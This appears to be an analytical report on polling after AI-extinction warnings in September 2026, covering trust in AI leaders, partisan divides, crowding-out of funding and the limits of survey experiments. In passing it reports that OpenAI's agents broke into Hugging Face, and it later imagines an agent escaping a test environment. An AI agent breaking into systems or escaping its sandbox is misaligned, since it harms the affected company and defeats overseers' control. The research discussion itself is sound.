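Most adults in the AP-NORC poll, which asked about each goal separately, also rated minimising environmental harm as highly important. Promoting innovation and competing with China, the goals closest to the president's case for speed, were rated lowest. About half of adults rated innovation highly, and slightly fewer did so for competing with China. The poll has no earlier reading with the same wording, so it can't show whether concern for workers or the environment was even higher in August.

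There is less evidence about children. Quinnipiac's question on education is the closest, and its latest result in the table is from March. A parent's fear of chatbots that befriend teenagers also differs from a fear for the schools.

Quinnipiac also asked which worried people more, humans using AI to harm humanity or autonomous AI agents doing so. After more than two weeks of headlines about AI wiping us out, 52 per cent said humans and 33 per cent said agents. If extinction warnings had crowded out worry about human misuse, more people would presumably have chosen agents than humans.

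### Trust in the people who warned

In the same poll, 74 per cent of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Forty-five per cent of all respondents had none, and 3 per cent had a lot.

Distrust was already widespread before the warnings, so they may not explain this result. In the August 2023 poll in Public Citizen's memo, 82 per cent did not trust technology executives to regulate themselves. In May 2026, CBS News (2026) reported that big majorities thought AI companies were promoting AI to gain power and replace workers. Neither question matches Quinnipiac's, so the size of any fall in trust in September is unknown.

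Quinnipiac's question also doesn't separate people who distrust Amodei because they have stopped believing his warning, and think he is exaggerating to sell software, from people who distrust him because they believe it and are appalled that he keeps building AI. Politico's question comes closer to measuring what the critics predicted. A week after Coxon resigned, about half of respondents thought that AI leaders who say the technology could kill humanity believe it, and 26 per cent thought they say it as marketing. It is unknown how many saw the warnings as marketing in August, and a respondent could also consider the leaders sincere but wrong.

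These findings all concern executives. The pollsters did not ask people whether they trusted Coxon, or scientists such as Geoffrey Hinton who no longer work for an AI company. Campaigners have the most reason to protect the credibility of Coxon and these scientists.

Trump, who dismissed the warnings, has the most clearly negative rating. AP-NORC found that 67 per cent disapproved of how he was handling AI. Many of them would disapprove of his handling of any issue, so this is weak evidence that dismissing the warnings reduced his support.

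The public showed little sign of resignation. In Quinnipiac's poll, 91 per cent thought it important for the United States to establish guardrails for AI, and 86 per cent wanted companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. The 17 per cent who think destruction almost certain, whom Landymore calls "quite fatalistic", may expect it only on the present course and want to change that course. Politico could check by counting how many of them favour a pause.

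### A gap between the parties

The sharpest change in any repeated question is in the gap between liberals and conservatives. In 2023, 42 per cent of American liberals and 45 per cent of conservatives were concerned that AI would cause the end of humanity. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* puts the figures in September 2026 at 61 per cent and 44 per cent. Liberals went from being 3 points less likely than conservatives to be concerned to being 17 points more likely.

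On average, conservatives did not move against the message, since their one-point change is well within sampling error. The gap opened because liberals became more worried.

Much of the shift came before September. A Fox News poll in December 2025 found that worry about AI had risen 13 points among liberals in two years, compared with 7 points among all voters. By April 2026, 53 per cent of Republicans viewed AI favourably, while 61 per cent of Democrats viewed it unfavourably (Fox News, 2026). The University of Wisconsin survey that found no party divide on AI was from October 2025, so either the divide opened quickly that winter or the survey's questions did not detect it.

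After the warnings, the parties disagreed more about what to do than about the danger. Blaze Media's *Poll* (2026) breaks down Politico's results by 2024 vote.

| Answer | Harris voters | Trump voters |
|---|---|---|
| AI will almost certainly destroy humanity | 17% | 17% |
| Significant risk | 26% | 17% |
| Moderate risk | 29% | 27% |
| Pause development | 58% | 44% |
| Continue development | 28% | 40% |
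| Don't know whether to pause | 13% | 16% |

The most frightened group is the same size on both sides. Nearly all the difference in perceived risk is in the "significant" row. Even among Trump's voters, slightly more people supported a pause than carrying on. Blaze Media, a conservative outlet, presented the results as showing that both sides share the fear. AP-NORC found a wider gap on speed, where about three-quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans said AI is developing too fast.

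Public First put the same questions to more than 2,000 people in each of Britain, Canada, France, Germany and Spain. The Ukrainian-language IRTAFAX's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026) reports that between 45 and 51 per cent favoured a pause across these five countries and the United States, so Americans were typical. In Europe and Canada, wariness was common among supporters of different parties, while the political divide was clearer in the United States. Nearly half of Trump's voters thought America should keep its lead in AI even if that meant taking risks. This suggests that the American split comes more from rivalry with China and the president's position than from dislike of the people giving the warnings.

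The issue is not yet partisan. Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a ban on developing superintelligence, and Steve Bannon, a close ally of Trump, also called for federal action. Few people in the AP-NORC poll thought either party was better at handling AI. *Nature* lost trust among Trump supporters by endorsing Joe Biden, and that precedent would be more worrying if the warnings came to sound like a Democratic cause.

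### Warnings or incidents?

The September warnings followed a bad summer for the AI companies. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face in July, and the details were still coming out when Coxon resigned. The Wall Street Journal describes his warning as the tipping point for hostility that had been building for months over surveillance cameras, data centres, jobs and the break-in. Rakesh Shah, a vice-president at the security company Quest Software, said the Anthropic posts and the break-in had together changed how his customers talked about AI.

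Daniel Roher released a documentary about the risks of AI in March 2026 and had expected it to have a bigger impact. In the week of Coxon's warning, friends and relatives began calling him to ask how worried they should be. The comparison is crude, but the film's message was the same in both months, so whatever changed its audience happened in between. That could be the break-in, seeing an insider give up his job, or the volume of coverage.

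The August Reuters/Ipsos poll narrows this down a little, because it came after Hugging Face disclosed the break-in and before Coxon spoke. September probably added less than 7 points to the share who think AI harms society, and may have added nothing. Quinnipiac polled in March, before the break-in and the warnings, and again in September, after both, and the answers barely changed. Both questions are about harm in general, so fear of extinction could have jumped without changing the answers to either. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* reported rising worry in Britain in the week of the warnings.

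Surveys that happened to be under way on 8 September could give researchers better evidence. People interviewed on the 7th and the 9th had lived through the same summer, but only those interviewed on the 9th could have heard Coxon. If the two groups are similar in age, party and so on, researchers can treat the earlier one as a rough control group. Comparing people who followed the news with people who didn't would be much less reliable, because people who follow AI news were probably more worried to begin with.

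### Attention and money since 2023

The critics also feared that extinction warnings would draw attention and funding away from groups working on present harms. Polls of individuals can't measure this, but grants made after the first wave of warnings, in the spring of 2023, provide some evidence. In 2021 the Ford Foundation had granted the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased software, $570,000 over five years. In August 2023, three months after the Center for AI Safety's statement, it granted the group $1.33 million over three years, nearly four times as much a year. It also raised its annual support for the Distributed AI Research Institute, where Alex Hanna works, by about two-thirds. Foundations take months to decide on grants, so some of this money may reflect decisions made before the warnings. Still, the increases make an immediate collapse in funding hard to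 believe.

Governments' responses were more mixed. Members of Congress introduced bills that year on deepfakes, privacy and workers' rights. But at the British government's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, three of the four discussions of risk covered subjects related to extinction, and only one covered democracy, civil rights and fairness. The organisers said existing national and international bodies were best placed to deal with present harms.

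Google searches for "algorithmic bias", "AI ethics" and "copyright" all rose after the spring of 2023, but ChatGPT was increasing interest in everything to do with AI at the time, so the rise alone proves little. Once general interest in AI is taken into account, more searching about extinction went with slightly less searching about copyright, which is the only hint of crowding out in the search data. For most other present harms, there was no clear link in either direction.

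Trippenbach and colleagues used search data to make the opposite complaint, that the warnings had attracted too little attention. Searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low through the 2023 statement and the British summit. Searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until late August 2025, when the press reported on suicides linked to chatbots, including that of the teenager Adam Raine. They took this as a sign that a child's death, unlike an abstract catastrophe, leads people to look for rules.

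The spike in August 2025 is evidence for that view. The flat line before it is weaker evidence, because search charts usually show interest as a share of the peak, so one spike can make years of modest interest look like none. Since then, Wikipedia's extinction page has had a record number of readers, which shows that the subject can also attract wide interest, at least when an insider resigns over it and AI agents have just broken into a company. Those readers may not have wanted regulation, but Gottheimer says the constituents who wrote to him that week were asking what Congress was doing.

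In 2023, interest in extinction surged, then faded within months. The Annenberg Public Policy Center asked roughly 1,300 adults the same core questions about AI in February and March 2026 and again in June and July. A third round this winter would show how much of September's alarm remained after the news coverage faded.

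## What a one-session experiment can show about lasting harm to reputation

A survey repeated this winter would measure how much alarm remained, but any harm to the reputation of the people who raised the alarm could take years to develop.

Suppose a researcher ran the missing experiment on trust and found that people shown an extinction warning trusted its author as much as the control group did. That would be good evidence against a large loss of trust in the first ten minutes, but not against one that builds up later, so campaigners would be wrong to quote it as proof that warnings are safe.

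### What is left after a month

Some of the best evidence on how long the effect of a single reading lasts comes from newspaper opinion pieces. In *The Long-lasting Effects of Newspaper Op-Eds on Public Opinion*, Coppock, Ekins and Kirby (2018) recruited 3,571 people through Mechanical Turk, an Amazon website where people do small tasks for pay. They randomly assigned each person to read nothing or one of five op-eds arguing for libertarian positions, such as a flat tax. Everyone answered questions about the policies straight away, and the researchers invited them to answer again after 10 and 30 days without rereading anything.

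Readers at first moved 0.43 to 0.92 points towards the author's view on seven-point scales. Ten days later, about half of the effect had gone. Coppock and colleagues expected the decline to continue, but the effect at 30 days was about as large as at 10. If it had kept halving every ten days, only an eighth of the original effect would have been left by then.

Their explanation is that an op-ed brings certain thoughts to the front of the reader's mind, which wears off, and teaches the reader something, which lasts. A warning might affect trust in the same two ways. Irritation at a gloomy text may be gone within the week, while the conclusion that this professor exaggerates may stay. A one-session experiment measures both effects together.

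The op-ed study asked about policies, not about the authors, so the comparison is loose. Nearly a third of its participants skipped the last survey. Dropout could distort a study of trust more, because people annoyed by a warning have a reason to ignore the next survey invitation.

Hoes and Gilardi could have tested whether the effect of their headlines about AI lasted four months by questioning some of their February 2024 participants again in June. They excluded those participants from their June study, which kept the first study from influencing answers in the second, but they could have surveyed some of them separately.

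### What 1,200 people per group can detect

The largest Zurich study had about 1,200 people per group. Researchers usually call an experiment reliable for a given effect if it would detect that effect four times out of five. With n people in each of two groups, the smallest difference that meets this standard, in standard deviations, is about

2.8 × √(2/n).

The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, for the usual significance threshold, and 0.84, for a four-in-five chance of detecting a real effect. With 1,200 readers per group, the smallest drop in trust that the experiment has that chance of detecting is 0.11 standard deviations. If trust is rated from 0 to 10 with a standard deviation of two points, that is a drop of about 0.23 points, the same average change as if 23 readers in 100 had each lowered their rating by one point.

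To detect a loss of 0.02 standard deviations, a researcher would need 2 × (2.8/0.02)², or about 39,000 people per group. Two groups would need about 78,000 people, roughly seven times as many as in all three Zurich studies combined.

If the true loss were 0.02, an experiment with 1,200 participants per group would have only an 8 per cent chance of a significant result, compared with 5 per cent if there were no loss. Any significant estimate would also be misleading, because it would have to be at least 0.08 in size, four times the true loss. About one significant result in eleven would point the wrong way, suggesting that the warning had raised trust.

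### What fifty warnings add up to

A single extinction warning that lowered trust in the speaker by 0.02 standard deviations would matter little, but a person who follows the news may hear such a warning every week. The total loss then depends on how much trust recovers between warnings. The table assumes 50 weekly warnings, each of which lowers trust by that amount.

| What happens to the loss | After 1 warning | After 50 warnings | A year after the last |
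|---|---|---|---|
| None of it fades | 0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Half of each loss fades within a week, the rest stays | 0.02 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| A tenth of the total fades each week | 0.02 | 0.20 | About 0 |
| Half of the total fades each week | 0.02 | 0.04 | About 0 |

A loss of one standard deviation would be a disaster for the speaker. The average listener would end up trusting the speaker as little as the most distrustful sixth did at the start, a bigger drop than *Nature* suffered among Trump supporters by endorsing Biden. A loss of 0.04 that vanishes within weeks is harmless. All four rows start from the same 0.02, so an experiment that stops after one warning can't distinguish between them, even with 78,000 participants.

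The second row roughly follows the pattern in the op-ed study, but nobody knows whether trust changes over time the way opinions on tax do. The table is also based on the assumption that every warning does equal damage. The first few probably do most of the damage, because by the tenth a listener has made up their mind about the speaker. If each warning did a tenth less damage than the one before and nothing faded, the total would level off at 0.20.

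Most Americans followed the news of September 2026, so most of the control group in any new experiment will already have heard some version of the warning. The experiment would measure the effect of one more warning. If it found no loss of trust, either the warnings do no damage or they had done it before the experiment began. Experiments from before September, such as the Zurich ones, are more useful here, although the 2023 warnings had reached many of their participants too.

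### Reading because the survey requires it

Nearly everyone in a survey experiment receives the message, but in ordinary life people often skip it. *Are Survey Experiments Externally Valid?* (Barabas and Jerit, 2010) measured the difference using a real warning about Medicare, the American health insurance programme for older people. Each spring, Medicare's trustees estimate when its trust fund will run out of money.

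In March 2007, a polling firm showed 346 randomly chosen people a short passage with the expected dates, 2018 for Medicare and 2040 for Social Security, the state pension. A control group of 163 people read nothing. Forty per cent of the readers said Medicare was in crisis, compared with 29 per cent of the control group.

On 23 April the trustees' new report triggered the first official funding warning in the programme's history. The firm then questioned the control group again, and the share who saw a crisis was still 29 per cent. Among the 53 people whose main news source had reported the dates, the share rose from 28 to 34 per cent, but chance could easily explain a rise that size in so small a group.

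A second firm asked people how confident they were that Medicare would keep up its benefits. Barabas and Jerit assumed that graduates had seen more of the coverage. After the real warning, the share of graduates with no confidence fell from 27 to 23 per cent, while among everyone else it rose from 20 to 22. In the survey experiment, the passage had slightly lowered confidence. The reversal may be due to chance (P = 0.14), but it shows why a survey experiment may not reliably predict even the direction of a real effect.

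This is mostly good news for people worried about backlash. If making participants read a message exaggerates how much it persuades, it probably also exaggerates how much trust the author loses, because many of the people a warning would annoy would never read it outside the experiment. Coppock and colleagues think their own effects may be an upper bound for the same reason.

However, the Medicare warning was a minor story. Barabas and Jerit counted 54 newspaper and television reports over five weeks, excluding reprints. The resignation at Anthropic was a much bigger story, so ordinary people's exposure in September 2026 may have been closer to that of survey participants.

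### When the other side replies

Someone who dislikes a warning may hear of it only from a columnist who mocks it, and one-session experiments seldom show participants such mockery. Attacks on alarm also persuade people. Coppock and colleagues tested five op-eds, including one by the climate sceptic Richard Lindzen, who accused politicians of bullying scientists who challenge "alarmist claims about the climate". Its readers moved 0.43 points away from calling climate change a crisis, on a scale that ran to "not a problem at all". They read no reply from the scientists he criticised, and the Zurich participants likewise read nothing from people who think extinction far-fetched.

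In *Counter-Framing Effects*, Chong and Druckman ran an experiment over time to test when a competing presentation of an issue works best and how often people need to hear it. The best strategy depended on the audience. People who were motivated to form strong opinions from the first presentation tended to defend them against later competing ones, at least under some conditions.

If that holds for opinions about people, the first description of a speaker could matter a great deal. Listeners who first hear that Jacob Coxon quit his job over the danger of AI may dismiss the charge that he is helping to sell it, and the reverse may happen if they hear the charge first. A one-session experiment can vary the order of the two descriptions, but it can't separate them by two weeks of other news.

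### Are participants trying to please?

Demand effects, in which participants give the answers they think researchers want, are a common objection to survey experiments, but the evidence on them is reassuring. Mummolo and Peterson (2018), in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, repeated five experimental designs from political science with more than 12,000 participants. They told some participants, chosen at random, what the researchers expected to find. The effects were no larger among these participants, though they should have been if people wanted to please the researchers. Even paying people to give the expected answers did not consistently produce demand effects.

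Economists can check how far an experiment's results depend on participants giving the answers they think the researchers want. *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand* (de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth, 2017) tested a method on eleven standard laboratory games with around 19,000 people. The researchers told participants which answers they were hoping for and measured how far the answers moved. The shift puts bounds on what people would have said without that pressure. A later review, *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?* (de Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson), concludes that good design is normally enough to deal with the problem and that bounds work well where doubts remain.

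*Hey participants in survey experiments aren't paying attention* (2019), a post on a statistics blog, offers a less comforting explanation for Mummolo and Peterson's result. In it, the researcher Gaurav Sood suggests that participants don't act on the researchers' wishes because many of them aren't paying attention. Those participants would miss the warning too. If a fifth of participants skip the text, the average effect shrinks by a fifth, and the researcher needs about 1.6 times as many people to detect it, or 61,000 per group instead of 39,000.

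This reassurance also doesn't extend to every study of AI warnings. Mummolo and Peterson tested randomized online experiments. The audience that Kestin and Soares questioned at a live event, and the friends and family in Noah Wilson's pilot, had more reason to be polite. Asking about a writer's honesty right after showing their text would also make a study's purpose obvious. Researchers could disguise it by asking about several people, only one of whom had written the text.

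### The questions and the people left out

Hoes and Gilardi did not ask whether people trusted whoever gave the warning. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) describes a study that uses two surveys and a packet of reading to test whether humanlike descriptions of AI change people's views of it. Some of its questions are about loss of human control, the effectiveness of safety testing, and whether the user, the company or the AI system is most to blame when AI does harm. Blame is close to distrust, but a person can blame a company and still believe its warnings.

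The choice of speaker is also a problem. Battiston and colleagues attributed their statements about AI and jobs to a fictitious politician so that respondents would not mistake them for a real leader's speech. This allows a clean comparison between the statements, but an invented politician has no reputation to damage and will give no later speeches. If researchers use a real name instead, most respondents will either already have a firm opinion of the person or never have heard of them.

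A larger gap is that no published experiment appears to have tested how extinction warnings affect a speaker's standing with legislators, their staff, officials, journalists or other researchers. A scientist who warns about extinction probably worries more about what these groups think than about the opinions of 1,200 Prolific participants.

Coppock and colleagues show that such people can be studied, though with difficulty. They emailed 32,498 journalists, legislative staff, academics, financiers and others who work on or near policy, and 2,181 completed the survey, about 7 per cent. Many journalists replied that their employers didn't allow them to take surveys. According to *Errata on Coppock, Ekins and Kirby (2018)*, a later list of corrections, the op-eds moved these professionals' views by 0.28 standard deviations on average, compared with 0.52 for the Mechanical Turk sample. The Mechanical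 Turk average includes a climate op-ed that the professionals didn't read, and it rises to 0.58 on the four op-eds that both samples read.

Professionals were about half as easy to persuade as the public. If their trust is also harder to move, warnings would damage a speaker's reputation less with them than with the public. But their trust might move more than their opinions did, because people who deal with the same experts for years have more chances to notice a failed prediction and remember better who made it.

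This is hard to test in a small population. The United States Congress has 535 members. If all of them took part in a two-group experiment, the smallest loss of trust it could reliably detect would be 0.24 standard deviations. If only 7 per cent took part, as with the emailed professionals, the smallest detectable loss would be more than 0.9 standard deviations.

### Whether the warning seems to come true

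The harm a warning does to reputation also depends on what happens afterwards, which researchers cannot randomly assign. People would judge Coxon's warning very differently after ten quiet years than after two more break-ins like the one at Hugging Face.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a warning lowers trust in its author by 0.1 standard deviations if nothing alarming happens in the next decade and raises it by 0.3 if there is a serious incident. The warning then raises expected trust in the author if the chance of an incident is above 0.1/(0.1 + 0.3), or 25 per cent. An experiment run in the week of the warning would measure neither change, because both come later.

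Critics and campaigners may therefore agree about how the public reacts to warnings and still disagree about whether warnings are wise. A critic who thinks AI is harmless expects ten years without an incident to discredit the scientist who gave the warning, while a campaigner expects incidents to vindicate the scientist. Survey experiments can help to estimate how much reputation the scientist would gain or lose, but not the chance of an incident, which depends on AI rather than public opinion.

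### Studies that would say more

No published study of extinction warnings about AI appears to use any of the following five designs. The closest are before-and-after studies such as the one at Harvard, which don't follow the audience after the session ends.

Researchers could test repeated warnings by showing one group a warning every week for a year and a control group something unrelated, then measuring trust at the end and a year later. This would take far fewer people than trying to detect a loss of 0.02, because the losses would have time to add up. About 400 people per group would be enough to detect a total loss of 0.20, which covers the first three rows of the table above. The second measurement would distinguish the second row from the third. The experiment would miss the 0.04 loss in the last row, but that is too small to worry about.

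Having 800 people read 50 warnings each over a year might even be cheaper than having 78,000 people read one. At the dollar per survey that Coppock and colleagues paid on Mechanical Turk, it would cost $40,000, about half as much. But many people would drop out during the year, so the researchers would have to recruit many more than 800 at the start. They would also be paying people to read warnings they might otherwise skip.

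**Stories about earlier warnings.** Participants could read about a scientist who once warned of some smaller danger from AI, such as an agent breaking out of a test environment. They would be randomly assigned to read that the danger arrived, that it failed to arrive, or that it failed to arrive because the government acted on the warning. Everyone would then read a new warning from the same scientist and rate how much they believed it. The differences between the groups would give rough values for the gain and loss in the invented example. The third story matters because an effective warning can look like a false one. Barabas and Jerit's results suggest that reading about an event in a survey would affect people more than living through it.

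**Regional campaigns.** A campaign group that plans to advertise everywhere could randomly choose which areas come first, then survey people in all of them before the advertisements reach the later areas. The audience would be ordinary people who could ignore the advertisements. But people in the same area resemble one another, so each extra interview there adds less information. If the researchers interview 100 people in each of 50 areas, and answers within an area have a correlation of 0.01, the 5,000 interviews give about as much information as 2,500 independent ones. Split between two groups, that sample can reliably detect a loss of 0.11, much like the largest Zurich study. National news would also reach every area, so the study would measure only what the local campaign added to it.

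Researchers could measure what officials do, for example by emailing all of the roughly 7,400 US state legislators a real offer of a briefing on AI. Half the emails would mention that the sender had publicly warned of human extinction from AI. If about 10 per cent of legislators normally replied, the experiment could reliably detect a difference of 2 percentage points between the two groups. The sender would have to be real and the briefing would have to take place, since an invented offer would waste officials' time and, if discovered, damage the trust the researchers wanted to study.

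Pollsters could ask every year how far people trust particular organisations and scientists that have warned of extinction, and similar ones that haven't. The comparison matters because trust in all kinds of institutions may be falling anyway. Surveys of 1,300 people a year, about the size of Annenberg's, could reliably detect a change of about 5.5 percentage points, so a loss of one point a year would take five or six years to show. Neither Annenberg nor Quinnipiac asked about Geoffrey Hinton or the Center for AI Safety by name, so there is no starting figure from before September 2026 for measuring any trust they lost because of the warnings.
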